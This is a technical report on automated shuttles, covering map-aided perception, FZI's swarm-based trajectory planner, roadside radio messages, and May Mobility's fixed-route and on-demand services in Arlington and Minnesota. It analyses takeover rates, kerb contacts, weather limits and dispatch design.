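All three measured average precision, shown in the table on a scale of 0 to 100. This score rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms. The datasets and scoring rules differ, so only the two scores within a row can be compared.

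| Study | Sensors in use | Map input | Score without map | Score with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Lidar and cameras | Scene reconstructions | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| Käppeler and colleagues, nuScenes data | Cameras | Lidar points from earlier drives | 44.7 | 48.1 |
| Käppeler and colleagues, Argoverse 2 data | Cameras | Lidar points from earlier drives | 37.8 | 40.1 |
| Zhou and Krähenbühl | Cameras | Map labels | 32.9 | 33.5 |
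| Zhou and Krähenbühl | Cameras | Learned memory | 32.9 | 36.6 |

The gains are modest, and they are smaller for pedestrians, whom a shuttle most needs to detect, than for vehicles. In Waymo's experiment, the score for vehicles rose from 83.7 to 86.5, and the score for pedestrians rose only from 79.8 to 80.5. Detection with cameras improved more, probably because cameras measure distance poorly and a map helps to correct this. On the Argoverse 2 data, the average error in an object's position fell from 70 to 65 cm.

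Käppeler and colleagues excluded the current drive from their maps, so their test resembles the situation of a shuttle returning to a familiar street. Repeated drives also seem to help, since a combined detection score rose by 3.7 points on streets that at least two other drives had covered, compared with 2.0 points over all streets. *Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for maps built from camera images, with gains of 1.8 to 1.9 points on well-covered roads and 1.2 overall. A shuttle on a loop passes every street many times a day, so its gains should be close to the best case.

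None of this reduced the computing. Waymo's detector took 245 milliseconds per frame without the map and 452 with it. At 19 km/h the shuttle travels another 1.1 metres in the extra time, which could offset some of the benefit of better detection. The large model had not been optimised for speed, and Zhou and Krähenbühl's learned memory added only about 3% to the running time. Still, the map in these experiments made perception more accurate while requiring as much computing or more. In Ulm, using the next manoeuvre to guide perception reduced the computing, but there is no evidence of how it affected accuracy.

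Zhou and Krähenbühl also switched off the cameras. The detector with the map reached 0.438 on nuScenes' overall detection score with all six cameras working and 0.077 with none. It had learned from the map where cars tend to be, but it couldn't tell from the map where they were at that moment.

A detector can also become too dependent on its map. When Käppeler and colleagues removed the map from a detector trained with one, its precision fell to 36.8, below the 37.8 of a detector trained without one. Hiding random parts of the map during training raised the precision without the map to 37.5. *NavMapFusion* (2025) found the same problem in software that draws the road layout from sensor data and a simple navigation map, which sometimes left out parts of the road that were visible to its sensors but missing from its map.

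Maps also help with prediction. *AMap* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a program predicts trajectories when parts of its lane map, generated from live camera images, are erased. Erasing the half ahead of the vehicle increased the average error by 9.7%, the error at the end of the predicted path by 14% and the share of clear misses by 21%. Erasing the half behind had little effect. This supports giving priority to the map ahead, but not switching off the rear sensors, since the experiment removed only lane lines and left the other road users in place.

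### When bookings decide the route

An on-demand shuttle knows its route as soon as the dispatch system assigns a trip, so it can choose its sensors as it would on a fixed route. Other software already uses planned routes. *SD-RouteFusion* (2026), for example, feeds the route from an ordinary navigation system into a network that predicts the vehicle's own path.

Developers do not know the mix of manoeuvres at design time, but it has a limited effect on the energy saving. With UNICARagil's modules, driving straight saves about 32% and "manoeuvring" about 22%, so a service that spent half its time in roundabouts and shared streets would still save about 27%. An engineer who sizes the battery can assume 22%.

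Safety is harder to check in advance for an on-demand service than for a fixed route. On the way to Alsdorf, the shuttle spends about 11 seconds in total turning left. Engineers could visit each junction where it turns left, see where traffic comes from and have the sensors also cover the rear-right region, where a car might appear during the turn. In an on-demand area, the rule for left turns has to work at every junction where a booking might send the shuttle, including those it rarely uses.

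The route can also change during the trip. If a new booking requires a right turn where the original route went straight, the front-right module has to leave standby before the shuttle reaches the junction. If the sensors cannot be ready in time, the planner would need to reject the change and send the shuttle on to the next junction.

Accuracy may also vary more between streets, because bookings are not spread evenly over a district. The shuttle would collect many recordings of the road to the station but few of a cul-de-sac, so its map would improve detection less there. Zhou and Krähenbühl's memory needs further training for each new place, although the rest of the detector can stay unchanged. An operator who adds a neighbourhood would have to drive through it several times before the map could help the shuttle there as much as it does on its usual streets.

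## A research shuttle that plans its own path

In Ann Arbor, a van parked in the lane could hold up a Navya shuttle because the shuttle had no stored path around it. The FZI Research Center for Information Technology in Karlsruhe, Germany, has converted shuttles to plan such a path themselves. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (Ochs, Yazgan and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them driving indoors at a three-day trade fair. Lidars at its two stops and a pedestrian crossing with its own signals sent the shuttle information by radio.

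At the fair, the shuttle went back and forth between the two stops. A safety driver selected each trip, and passengers did not book rides. But the vehicle came from EVA-Shuttle, an earlier project in which people in a Karlsruhe suburb booked rides through an app.

### On demand in Weiherfeld-Dammerstock

FZI's two shuttles, Ella and Anna, are EasyMile EZ10s that steer with both axles. FZI fitted them with six lidars and its own driving software (Ochs, Doll and colleagues, *One Stack to Rule them All*, 2024). The city's transport company, Verkehrsbetriebe Karlsruhe, ran the EVA-Shuttle service, which had a third vehicle, Vera. In its press release *Meilenstein im automatisierten ÖPNV* (2021), the company credits Bosch with the sensors, perception and localisation, and FZI with the planning.

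Barthelmes, Wilkes and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Exploring the determinants of autonomous minibus adoption*. It ran daily from 21 April to 30 June 2021 and then at weekends until 1 August. The operating area was about 1 km long and 200 to 700 metres wide, in a residential district with a suburban rail stop at its edge. The service had no fixed stops or timetable. The app directed passengers to a virtual stop, and the dispatch system combined similar trips. An attendant was on board for every ride, and the shuttle carried at most three passengers because of the pandemic.

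The authorities had approved the shuttles for 20 km/h, but they mostly drove at no more than 12 km/h. Barthelmes, Wilkes and colleagues (2022), in *Ein On-Demand- und Level 4-Kleinbus auf dem Testfeld Autonomes Fahren BW*, surveyed the neighbourhood and found that the average ride took 13 minutes. The area was only 1 km long, so many people could have walked just as fast. A shuttle driving steadily at 12 km/h would cover 2.6 km in 13 minutes, but these shuttles made long detours because they were not allowed through the main east–west street, and they also stopped for other passengers.

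Of the 202 people who gave usable answers, 38 had ridden the shuttle. About two thirds of these riders had made at least one request the service could not meet, and two thirds of the rides they described were simply to try it out. Among those who had never ridden, one in three gave the low speed as a reason.

Barthelmes and colleagues rate shuttles that follow stored paths at only Level 2 or 3, because a person has to take over when something blocks the path. They report the developers' claim that EVA-Shuttle was the first minibus service in Germany to reach Level 4, with takeovers only in exceptional situations, but they do not give the number of takeovers. The two FZI shuttles returned to the district in January 2023 for SHOW, a European project, according to Hannover Messe's *The SHOW must go on!* (2023).

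### From a line to a corridor

A planner that follows a stored path sets only the speed, while FZI's planner must also find a path through a corridor, which its developers call the driving area.

Ochs, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Swarm Intelligence to Drive Autonomously*, describe how it does this. The planner looks 7.2 seconds ahead and divides this time into 24 steps of 0.3 seconds. For each step it chooses a distance *l* and a curvature *κ*, which together move the shuttle by

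(forward, sideways, rotation) = (*l* cos(*κl*/2), *l* sin(*κl*/2), *κl*)

At 12 km/h, one step is 1 metre long. In a bend with a radius of 10 metres (*κ* = 0.1 per metre), each step moves the shuttle almost 1 metre forward and 5 cm sideways, and turns it by 5.7 degrees. The planner therefore has to choose 48 numbers instead of the 24 it would need on a stored path. It also has to check every candidate line for collisions with kerbs and walls. In Ann Arbor, engineers did this check once, before the service started.

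The trajectory must keep a minimum distance from obstacles, stay in the corridor, respect the speed limit and be physically possible for the vehicle. Among the trajectories that meet these requirements, the planner looks for the one with the lowest total penalty. It adds penalties for things such as driving slower than desired, changing speed or direction abruptly, and passing close to obstacles. Engineers set the weight of each penalty in advance, and so decide how much discomfort to accept for an extra 10 cm of clearance.

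### A swarm of trajectories

The planner finds a low-cost trajectory by particle swarm optimisation. A "particle" is one complete candidate trajectory, and the planner works with 60 of them:

1. It reuses the best trajectory from the previous round and others that are still valid, but drops 30% of these others at random so that the swarm does not get stuck on an old solution. It fills up the swarm with new candidates.
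2. It calculates the cost of each valid candidate.
3. It shifts each candidate towards the best version of itself so far and towards the best candidate in the whole swarm.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 50 times and passes on the best trajectory.

The shift in the third step is

*v*′ = *w*ᵥ*v* + *w*ₚ*u*₁(*p* − *x*) + *w*₉*u*₂(*g* − *x*), and then *x*′ = *x* + *v*′

where *x* is the candidate, *v* its previous shift, *p* its own best version and *g* the swarm's best. The *w*s are fixed weights, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1.

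As a simplified example, a trajectory can be described by how far it swerves to the left. Suppose a candidate swerves by 0.4 metres and its previous shift was 0.1 metres. Its own best swerve was 0.6 metres, and the swarm's best is 1.0 metres. With a weight of 0.5 on the previous shift, a weight of 1 on the distance to each best, and both random numbers at 0.5, the new shift is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.45 metres. The candidate now swerves by 0.85 metres.

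A round usually takes 11 milliseconds and never more than 23 on five cores of a powerful desktop processor. At 20 km/h the shuttle moves 6 cm in 11 milliseconds, so it can react quickly when somebody steps into the road. The method can also handle abrupt rules such as "no collision", which are difficult for optimisers that need smooth functions.

The disadvantage is that 50 repetitions may not produce the best solution, or even a good one. FZI's software therefore has "guards", separate checks that compare the finished trajectory with the latest sensor data. If a guard finds a violation, it replaces the planned speeds with a braking profile.

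Ochs and colleagues report that the shuttles drove more than 3,500 km with this planner in everyday suburban traffic. They call this driving entirely autonomous but again give no count of takeovers, so the planner cannot be compared with the one in Guangzhou, which needed a takeover every 13 km.

### Tight turns and exact stops

At the trade fair, the shuttle used the swarm for faster driving and a planner based on A* search for tight turns and for positioning at the stops. This is probably because very few trajectories are valid in a tight space, so a partly random search can miss them.

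A* builds a path from short pieces. It keeps a list of unfinished paths and always extends the one with the lowest

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the cost of the path so far and *h* an estimate of the cost still to come. If one unfinished path has cost 6 and needs about 5 more, and another has cost 4 and needs about 9 more, A* extends the first, because 11 is less than 13. As long as *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete path A* selects is the cheapest one that the pieces allow. A search like this can be slow, but a shuttle creeping up to a stop has more time than one in traffic.

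A program that FZI calls the switch box chooses between the planners. It ranks them and always tries to use the highest-ranked one. It switches to a new planner only if that planner has finished its calculation in time and its trajectory is close enough to the current one in position and heading. A larger difference could make the steering jerk during the switch. The same check allows the shuttle to accept a trajectory from outside, such as from roadside equipment with a better view of a crowded space.

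### Passing a parked car

In the Ann Arbor example, the van left 2.7 metres of the 3.2-metre lane free, exactly the width the shuttle needed. A shuttle that can choose its own path only has to move 25 cm to the left and stays in its lane.

A parked car 1.9 metres wide that stands entirely in the lane is harder to pass. It leaves only 1.3 metres, so the shuttle needs 1.4 metres of the oncoming lane. The planner can use this space only if the corridor is widened. FZI's software makes that decision with a set of small rules. One rule shifts the result towards a wider corridor because of the parked car, while another shifts it towards a narrower one if traffic is coming. Each rule has a range of widths and a weight chosen by experts. The software adds up the weights and picks the width at which the rules balance. In an example from Ochs and colleagues, it widens the corridor by 2 metres, which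 would be enough here.

A compromise can also be useless. If the rules produced a compromise of 0.7 metres, the shuttle would not fit through. The result would still be safe, because the planner is not allowed to leave the corridor and would have to stop the shuttle behind the car.

The shuttle must see far ahead to check whether the oncoming lane is free. If it drives at 12 km/h and needs 28 metres to move out, pass the car and move back in, the manoeuvre takes 8.4 seconds. An oncoming car at 30 km/h covers 70 metres in that time, so the road must be clear for almost 100 metres. If the shuttle drove at 20 km/h, 70 metres would be enough. Driving slowly therefore increases the distance the shuttle must see before overtaking, even though it shortens the stopping distance. At 12 km/h, the manoeuvre also takes longer than the planner's horizon of 7.2 seconds, so the planner alone cannot ensure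 that the shuttle returns to its lane in time.

The shuttle must also judge whether the car is parked. This hardly matters on a stored path, because the shuttle waits either way. A shuttle that can overtake might pull out beside a queue at a red light, or beside a driver who is about to set off. FZI's tracking software treats objects that move more slowly than a set threshold as part of the fixed surroundings rather than as road users. Ochs and colleagues do not describe how the shuttle then distinguishes a parked car from a waiting one. Brake lights and indicators would help, but a lidar cannot reliably detect whether a lamp is lit.

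In one recorded case, a parked vehicle blocked the shuttle's lane just round the corner from a side street. The shuttle stopped at the line, turned out of the side street, drove around the vehicle and accelerated again. This shows that the method works on a real street, but not how often it fails.

### What the map still supplies

FZI's shuttles use maps in the Lanelet2 format, which divides the road into short pieces of lane called lanelets. Each lanelet has a left and a right edge with precise coordinates. The map also records which lanelets connect and which rules and traffic lights apply to each one.

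The route planner searches these connections for the best way to the destination, so an on-demand service does not need a separate stored path for every pair of stops. The software can also add a destination during a trip, after checking that the shuttle can reach it from its current route.

The lanelets on the chosen route then provide the edges of the corridor. The corridor can include a neighbouring lane only where the traffic rules allow the shuttle to cross into it. A map error, such as a solid line recorded as a broken one, could therefore lead the shuttle to overtake where overtaking is prohibited.

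| Task | What the map supplies | What sensors or radio messages must add |
|---|---|---|
| Find room to drive | Lane edges and permission to use the next lane | Obstacles and the free space between them |
| Enter a junction | Right of way and stop lines | Whether anybody is coming |
| Obey a signal | The lanes that the signal controls | Its current phase |
| Predict a car or cyclist | The lanes and turns ahead of them | Their position, speed and direction |
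| Pass a stopped vehicle | Where the shuttle may cross over | Oncoming traffic, and whether the vehicle will move |

To predict how road users will move, the software assumes that cars stay near the middle of their lane, cyclists stay near the edge, and pedestrians keep their current speed or acceleration.

### Signals and objects by radio

In Aachen, roadside stations checked a shuttle's measurements afterwards. At the trade fair, roadside equipment supplied data while the shuttle was driving, using four standard messages:

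| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SPATEM | Crossing | Current signal phase and the time until it changes |
| MAPEM | Crossing | Layout of the crossing and its lanes |
| CPM | Stops | Positions of the people their lidars had detected |
| CAM | Shuttle | Its position, speed, heading, indicators and doors |

A vehicle needs MAPEM to use signal phases because, as AustriaTech's *Digital infrastructure in the SHOW project* explains, it allows the vehicle to assign each signal state to the right part of a junction. FZI's software matches signal phases to its Lanelet2 map, so the shuttle does not have to find a traffic light in a camera image or recognise its colour. In Charlotte, an operator had to drive by hand when the shuttle was about to stop at a green light, and a message of this kind could have helped.

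Each stop had a lidar on its ceiling with a view in all directions. A computer removed the fixed background, grouped the remaining points into people and tracked them. This helps the shuttle account for people outside its own field of view, but it must still detect everyone within it.

The crossing could either stop pedestrians when the shuttle approached or make the shuttle wait for them. Pedestrians had a green signal whenever no shuttle was nearby.

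### What the trade fair measured

Ochs and colleagues recorded 207 trips between the two stops, with an average driving time of 124 seconds and a median of 109. Trips were faster when the shuttle had priority at the crossing. They took longer in the direction that required a turning manoeuvre.

The system ran for almost 20 hours, and pedestrians had a red signal for 64 minutes, or about 5% of the time. The share was low mainly because there was only one shuttle, which made about ten trips an hour. Each trip caused an average of 18 seconds of red. If a vehicle came every minute and caused the same delay, pedestrians would face a red signal about 30% of the time.

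The researchers counted 65 cases of people walking on red in 208 passes through the crossing, which forced the shuttle to stop, sometimes for more than 40 seconds. They believe most of these people were deliberately testing the shuttle, which visitors to a trade fair are probably more inclined to do than commuters. The signal indicated only that the shuttle had priority, so the shuttle needed its own sensors to detect whether the lane was free.

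The rest was a demonstration. The shuttle made no trips without data from the stops for comparison, so the trial cannot show whether the data made its driving safer or smoother. The team acknowledges that the stops need to detect passengers better, that the crossing cannot yet handle ordinary vehicles and that the shuttle still needs a safety operator.

In *Shuttle2x*, Kleine and Grimm (2026) report on an outdoor trial of cameras that their company, SONAH, mounted on street lamps. In Bad Wimpfen, a small town in the same state, one of these cameras sent messages to an automated shuttle about a narrow point at a pedestrian crossing. It detected objects best within about 10 metres, and beyond about 30 metres its results were usually unusable. Even if it were placed in the middle of the 100 metres that the overtaking shuttle needs to see, such a camera would cover only about 60 metres.

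It also did not reliably identify which lane a vehicle was in, so the developers defined zones that cover both lanes. These zones can show that a section is occupied, but not that the occupant is coming towards the shuttle. The shuttle needs the sensor's separate estimates of movement to detect an oncoming vehicle. These estimates are poor at a distance, where a moving vehicle can look stationary and the software may label it as parked. Pedestrians near the crossing caused many false reports of an occupied section.

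### When the link fails

At the fair, more of the radio messages about detected people were lost near the stop where glass windows stood between the shuttle and a roadside unit. Fewer were lost near the other stop, even though a concrete block was in the way. An engineer would struggle to predict this from a plan of the hall. Ochs and colleagues recorded where messages were lost but do not describe a fallback for the shuttle.

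The right fallback depends on what the shuttle uses the message for. If the message only adds information about people behind a corner, the shuttle can continue without it, provided it slows to a speed its own view allows. If the shuttle has no other way of knowing the signal phase, it must stop at the line. If messages stop briefly, the shuttle can use the last SPATEM, which contains the time until the next change, but a signal that adapts to traffic may change earlier.

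Missing messages about objects are harder to handle, because a shuttle that receives no report of a pedestrian cannot tell whether the road is empty or the sensor is broken. The messages in Bad Wimpfen partly solve this problem by listing the defined zones and the number of objects in each, so the sensor can report that a zone is empty. A shuttle could then treat every zone without a recent report as occupied.

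### The shuttle from Graz

In October 2026, Graz University of Technology in Austria announced an on-demand shuttle for up to 15 people, developed with Chinese partners. It relies more on roadside equipment than FZI's shuttle does. The project's funding record, FFG's *PECOP* (2025), proposes shared perception over 5G in place of expensive sensors in every vehicle. The announcement, idw's *Personalised Public Transport* (2026), describes a vehicle that still has its own lidar, radar and cameras, but also receives data from cameras at blind spots and other difficult places.

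If the network fails, an independent safety system brings the shuttle to a controlled stop. However, an outage could stop every shuttle in the area at once, some of them in junctions.

The shuttle has no fixed line and moves within a "route network". A central system plans the trips and uses breaks between them to charge the batteries, while each vehicle plans its own trajectory. The work was divided similarly in Karlsruhe, where the booking system supplied the trips and FZI's software did the driving. FFG's record does not specify whether the central system or the vehicle chooses the streets, and it does not mention a map for driving. The team built precise models of real streets, but for simulation.

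A test vehicle is driving in real traffic on a test route in China. The project demonstrated the service in Graz only in simulation, and vehicles for Austria are still being planned.

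## May Mobility's move from fixed routes to on-demand service

Unlike the team from Graz, the Ann Arbor company May Mobility already has experience carrying passengers in automated vehicles. It started on fixed routes in 2018 and later began driving passengers between stops they choose when they book. Its record shows what changes with the type of service, although the company also replaced its vehicles and improved its software over the same years.

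May Mobility ran a fixed loop in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and on-demand services in Grand Rapids, Minnesota (goMARTI), and Arlington, Texas. The Arlington service has the most detailed public evaluation. All three had a safety operator on board.

### A loop in Grand Rapids, Michigan

In July 2019, May Mobility began running shuttles on a 3.2-mile (5.1 km) loop with 22 stops along an existing bus line through the city centre. According to the National Academies' *LSAV Mini Case Studies*, a shuttle came every 20 minutes and rides were free. Each lap had 30 sets of traffic lights, about one every 170 metres, and 12 turns, only three of them to the left. The pandemic interrupted the service until August 2020.

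The company's shuttles at that time were Polaris GEMs, small low-speed electric vehicles with five seats for passengers and one for the operator. At first they could not take wheelchairs. The company planned to add an accessible shuttle in December 2019, and passengers would order it by telephone.

May Mobility kept its data on automated driving confidential, so it is not publicly known how much of the loop people drove by hand, or why. It also withheld this data for its fixed routes in Detroit, Columbus and Providence. In Detroit, cameras at important junctions backed up the shuttles' own sensors. Such cameras are affordable on a short route but would be expensive across a whole district.

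The difficulties of another manufacturer's shuttle are better documented. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 weeks of its service on a fixed urban route. Like the shuttles in Ann Arbor, it waited behind anything that blocked its path. It also braked for steam rising from manholes. After driving it round an obstacle manually, the operator had to return it to within 3 metres of the route and 10 degrees of the route's direction before switching the automation back on.

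### Booked rides in Arlington

The Arlington service, RAPID, covered one square mile (2.6 km²) that included the city centre and a university campus. The main source on the service is the Federal Transit Administration's *Arlington Rideshare, Automation, and Payment Integration Demonstration (RAPID) Final Report* (2023), which covers March 2021 to March 2022. The city, the university, May Mobility and its partner Via wrote the report, so it is not an independent evaluation.

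Via supplied the dispatch system and already ran vans with human drivers throughout Arlington. A passenger requested a ride in Via's app or by telephone. If the trip was within RAPID's area and hours, the passenger could choose between a van with a driver and an automated car, and saw the price and waiting time of each. Via's software then assigned a vehicle, chose the route and directed the passenger to a stop one or two blocks away. The area had more than 35 stops, none marked on the street.

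May Mobility had to prepare its largest network of streets yet for the on-demand service. Its staff examined the area on a computer, then visited it to check traffic, speed limits, road surfaces and the positions of traffic lights. They left out roads where traffic was too fast or where there were too many trees or too few buildings for reliable localisation. They collected map data with a Polaris GEM in summer 2020 and tested the finished map in November and December.

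The company then switched to the Lexus RX 450h, an ordinary hybrid car, and had to adjust the steering, the stops and the speeds at which the car approached them. The final fleet had four Lexuses and one wheelchair-accessible GEM.

RAPID provided 28,140 rides in its first year. When passengers had a choice, they took the automated car 74 to 93% of the time, depending on the month. May Mobility's *Arlington case study* gives a figure of 70%, which it interprets as the share of customers who prefer an automated vehicle. But students, who took 98.5% of the RAPID rides, rode free in the automated cars and paid at least $3 in Via's vans. The figure may therefore show little more than a preference for free rides, and the Federal Transit Administration concedes that charging for the automated rides might have reduced ridership.

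### Why operators took over in Arlington

The published share of time in automated mode ranged from 75 to 94% a month. It leaves out places where the operator always had to drive, such as unprotected left turns, in which a driver has no green arrow and must find a gap in the oncoming traffic. It also leaves out driving away from the mapped route. If *T* is the total driving time, *M* the time in compulsory manual zones, *O* the time off the route and *A* the time in automated mode, the published share is

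*A* / (*T* − *M* − *O*)

For example, a car might drive for 100 hours, including 15 in manual zones and 5 off the route, and be in automated mode for 72. The published share would leave out those 20 hours and come to 72/80, or 90%, although the car drove itself only 72% of the time. The evaluation does not give the hours in manual zones or off the route, so the automated share of all driving time in Arlington is unknown.

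The causes of takeovers are also listed without numbers. Some would also occur on a fixed loop, such as traffic lights that the software failed to detect, overgrown plants, narrow lanes and roadworks. Operators also drove manually in heavy rain in January 2022 and in freezing weather that February.

Other causes came from the on-demand service. If a passenger was not at the stop, the car had to wait, and the operator sometimes switched the automation off. A shuttle on a loop would have left. Until June 2021, operators also had to drive the cars back to the garage manually, because the dispatch system could not send them there.

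Shared rides, which began in July 2021, showed that the map covered too few streets. The dispatch system could use only mapped streets, so some routes were inefficient, and operators sometimes drove manually to pick people up or drop them off more conveniently. Better perception would not have helped, because the cars could already drive the streets on the map.

The cars touched the kerb five times, once at 22 mph (35 km/h) and otherwise at less than 5 mph. Nobody was hurt. An operator's error caused one contact, but the Federal Transit Administration attributes most to where the map placed the lane, which engineers then corrected. The first contact came in September 2021, more than five months after the launch. In an on-demand network, a mapping error at a turn can go unnoticed until a booking requires that turn, unless engineers test every permitted turn first.

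### Snow and empty driving in Minnesota

The goMARTI service ran in a town of about 11,000 people from October 2022, with five Toyota Sienna minivans. Passengers booked free rides through an app or a local call centre, and Via again supplied the dispatch software. *goMARTI* (2025), the final report on the service from Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), covers the first 27 months. Two May Mobility employees are among its authors.

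The service started with 69 stops and ended with 74, while the mapped network grew from 17 to 23 lane miles (27 to 37 km), counting each direction separately. May Mobility's *goMARTI* page gives the area as 5.13 square miles (13.3 km²). Douma and Weiner (2024), in *The Grand Iron Range CAV Initiative*, give it as 17 square miles, probably because they confused the area with the original 17 lane miles.

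The vans drove themselves 30.5% of the time in January 2023, but about 90% in most months of 2024. March and December 2023 are the best months to compare, because they had 15 and 14 days of snow and the temperature never fell to the limit of the vans' lidar. The automated share was 69.5% in March and 88.9% in December. Snow depth may explain part of the difference, since the first winter brought a near-record 110 inches (2.8 metres).

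The rest probably came from changes to the software, the map and the training. The company reduced speeds on side streets in winter and changed the routing to favour main roads, which the city ploughs first. Engineers also made the vans better at driving round snowbanks. MnDOT notes that some operators had been taking over unnecessarily and needed time to learn when it was safe to let the van drive.

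One road in Minnesota had too few fixed objects for localisation, so local students built objects that the vans could use as landmarks, and localisation improved. In Arlington, the company left such roads out of the network. The evaluation also describes two minor collisions, both at the rear of a van, and classes them as unrelated to the automation. One was with a scooter, and the other happened while the van was stopping briefly at a railway crossing.

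In 2024 the vans carried 11,566 passengers and drove 102,046 miles, or 8.8 miles (14 km) per passenger. They must have driven much of this distance empty, because the area is small. If it were a square, the longest trip along a street grid would be about 4.5 miles. Even if every passenger had ridden that far alone, the vans would have been empty for about half of their mileage. In 2023 they drove almost as far for half as many people, or 17.9 miles per passenger.

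Comparing vehicles only by the distance they drive themselves overlooks how many of those miles are empty. Empty miles give engineers test data but carry no passengers. Sharing can reduce them, but only 8% of goMARTI rides were shared in 2024, compared with 55 to 71% a month in Arlington once sharing was allowed. The University of Minnesota's *goMARTI policymaker summary* reports that the service helped to meet a need for accessible transport and that riders wanted more of it.

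### The loop and the networks side by side

| | Grand Rapids, Michigan | Arlington | Grand Rapids, Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 3.2-mile loop | Network in 1 square mile | 17, later 23 lane miles |
| Stops | 22 | More than 35 | 69, later 74 |
| Vehicles | Polaris GEM | Lexus RX 450h, one GEM | Toyota Sienna |
| Choice of streets | Fixed before the trip | Dispatch system | Dispatch system |
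| Average wait | 10 minutes if passengers arrive at random | 6 to 15.5 minutes, by month | 10 minutes in 2023, 9 in 2024 |
| Monthly automated share | Confidential | 75 to 94%, without manual zones | 30.5 to 92.6% |

The average wait was similar in all three places, although passengers who book can wait indoors. On a loop, the average wait stays the same as ridership grows, until the shuttles are full. But in Arlington it rose from 6 minutes in the quiet first weeks to between 12 and 15.5 minutes in most busy months.

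With 35 stops there are 35 × 34 = 1,190 possible trips. Many of them use the same streets, so engineers have to test every lane and every movement at a junction rather than every trip. A crossroads of two-way streets allows 12 movements, since a vehicle can arrive from four directions and turn left, turn right or go straight on. A loop that passes the crossroads once uses only one of them. The designers of a loop can also avoid most left turns, as they did in Michigan, but in a network without left turns the dispatch system would have to send vehicles on long detours.

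The comparison cannot show whether on-demand service makes automated driving less reliable, because the figure for the loop is missing and the places, vehicles and software all differ. The automated share also rose over time within both on-demand services, so time matters as well as the type of service. Grand Rapids, Michigan, would be a better test, because May Mobility and Via launched another service there in August 2021, according to METRO Magazine's *May Mobility, Via Launch 3 AV Services in 8-Month Span*. A comparison there would still require the confidential records from the loop.

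### When a trip has to be refused

In Arlington, if a request fell outside RAPID's area or hours, the app offered only a human-driven van, so passengers hardly noticed the refusal. Bad weather and roadworks did not necessarily lead to a refusal, because the operator could drive manually until conditions improved or the company updated the map.

The rules in Minnesota were more explicit:

- Below 0°F (−18°C), the lidar was outside its temperature range, and operators drove by hand.
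- At −22°F (−30°C), the cameras could no longer record the shift, and the service closed for the day.
- If the roads were unsafe at any temperature, the service closed, following a procedure meant to ensure that nobody was left stranded.

In 2023, operators drove the vans manually all day on 24 days, and the service closed on 3. In 2024, there were 7 manual days and 5 closed days. Without operators, the service would also have closed on all the manual days. A service with an automated share of 90% can therefore be available almost every day, but only because operators drive the rest.

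A dispatch system for vans without operators would need a stricter rule. It should accept a booking only if open streets connect the van to the passenger, the passenger to the destination, and the destination to a place where the van can wait safely. Every street on the way must also stay inside the ODD until the van has passed. In Arlington's slowest month, passengers waited 15.5 minutes on average, and a typical ride took about 7 minutes. For such a trip, the system would need to predict weather and road conditions almost 23 minutes ahead, plus the time the van needs to reach its waiting place.

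A single street closure can interrupt the whole service on a fixed loop, as building work did in Ann Arbor. An on-demand network often has another path, which the dispatch system can use once somebody has marked the closure on the map. But if the mapped network contains only one street between two neighbourhoods, closing it stops the shuttles from travelling between them, even if a human driver could use several others. In November 2023, goMARTI added a road through the middle of its area to connect the northern and southern parts and shorten waits. The road also provides an alternative when another connection closes.

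### Simulating several actions before choosing one

The dispatch system chooses the streets, but the vehicle still has to decide how to drive along them. May Mobility calls its method multi-policy decision making. The software repeats four steps throughout the trip:

1. It combines the lanes on the map with the positions and speeds of the road users that the sensors have detected.
2. It selects a few possible actions, such as continuing, slowing down, stopping or changing lane.
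3. It simulates each action, including how other road users might react. Stumpf, in *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi*, reports that these simulations reach up to 10 seconds ahead.
4. It scores the results for safety, comfort and progress, and carries out the action with the best score.

At 25 mph (40 km/h), a vehicle travels about 110 metres in 10 seconds. May Mobility's planner first chooses among a few types of behaviour, unlike FZI's planner in Karlsruhe, which searches for a complete trajectory.

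As a simplified example, suppose a van wants to turn left and a car is approaching. With probability *p* the car will continue straight on, and otherwise it will turn off. Turning now costs *C* points if the car continues and nothing if it turns off. Waiting costs 6 points, one for each second of delay. The expected cost of turning now is *pC*, so the van should turn only if

*pC* < 6

If engineers set *C* at 100, the van turns when the probability is below 6%, which would be reckless if a collision could result. With *C* at 10,000, it turns only below 0.06%. The software must then distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, which requires very realistic simulations.

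This may be one reason operators still made unprotected left turns by hand in both on-demand services. In March 2025, MnDOT still listed these turns as a future task.

The method should be more useful when the sequence of streets varies, because engineers cannot observe every turn for weeks and store a suitable speed or waiting point for it, as they could on the Michigan loop. A planner that simulates the traffic in front of it does not need a special rule for each place, but it still needs a correct map. In Arlington, most of the kerb contacts came from lanes mapped in the wrong position, and simulating more actions along those lanes would not have corrected the error.

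Neither evaluation compares this planner with another on the same streets. It is plausible that the planner makes on-demand driving easier, but the trials do not test this.

### Where the vans run without an operator

May Mobility first removed the operator in December 2023 in Sun City, a retirement community in Arizona. That service had ended by the time the company removed the operator in Peachtree Corners, Georgia, according to All Global News' *May Mobility Launches First Driverless Ride-Hail Service*. Speeda Edge reported that a small test in Ann Arbor, which began in November 2024, used one or two vans to carry employees and invited guests within an area of 2 square miles (5.2 km²). METRO Magazine describes a remote team that monitors the vans and helps when needed.

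The clearest case of a public service is Peachtree Corners, which has run without an operator since February 2025, according to *May Mobility Now Offers Autonomous Driverless Rides in Peachtree Corners* (2025), a statement from Curiosity Lab, the company's local partner. Future Transport-News' *May Mobility launches fully autonomous ride service in Atlanta* lists eight stops, all along Technology Parkway. All Global News calls the service ride-hailing, so passengers choose their trips, but on a single road the van meets little more variety than it would on a fixed line. The company had therefore removed the operator from a much simpler public service than the ones in Arlington and Minnesota.

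It is unclear which services still ran without an operator in late 2026. In November, Stumpf said the company had provided about 600,000 "commercial driverless rides" in the United States and Japan, but he did not list the sites. Most of these rides probably had an operator on board, because the known services without one were small. Arlington's service alone provided 113,108 rides before it ended in May 2025, according to the City of Arlington, and all rides in at least its first year had an operator.

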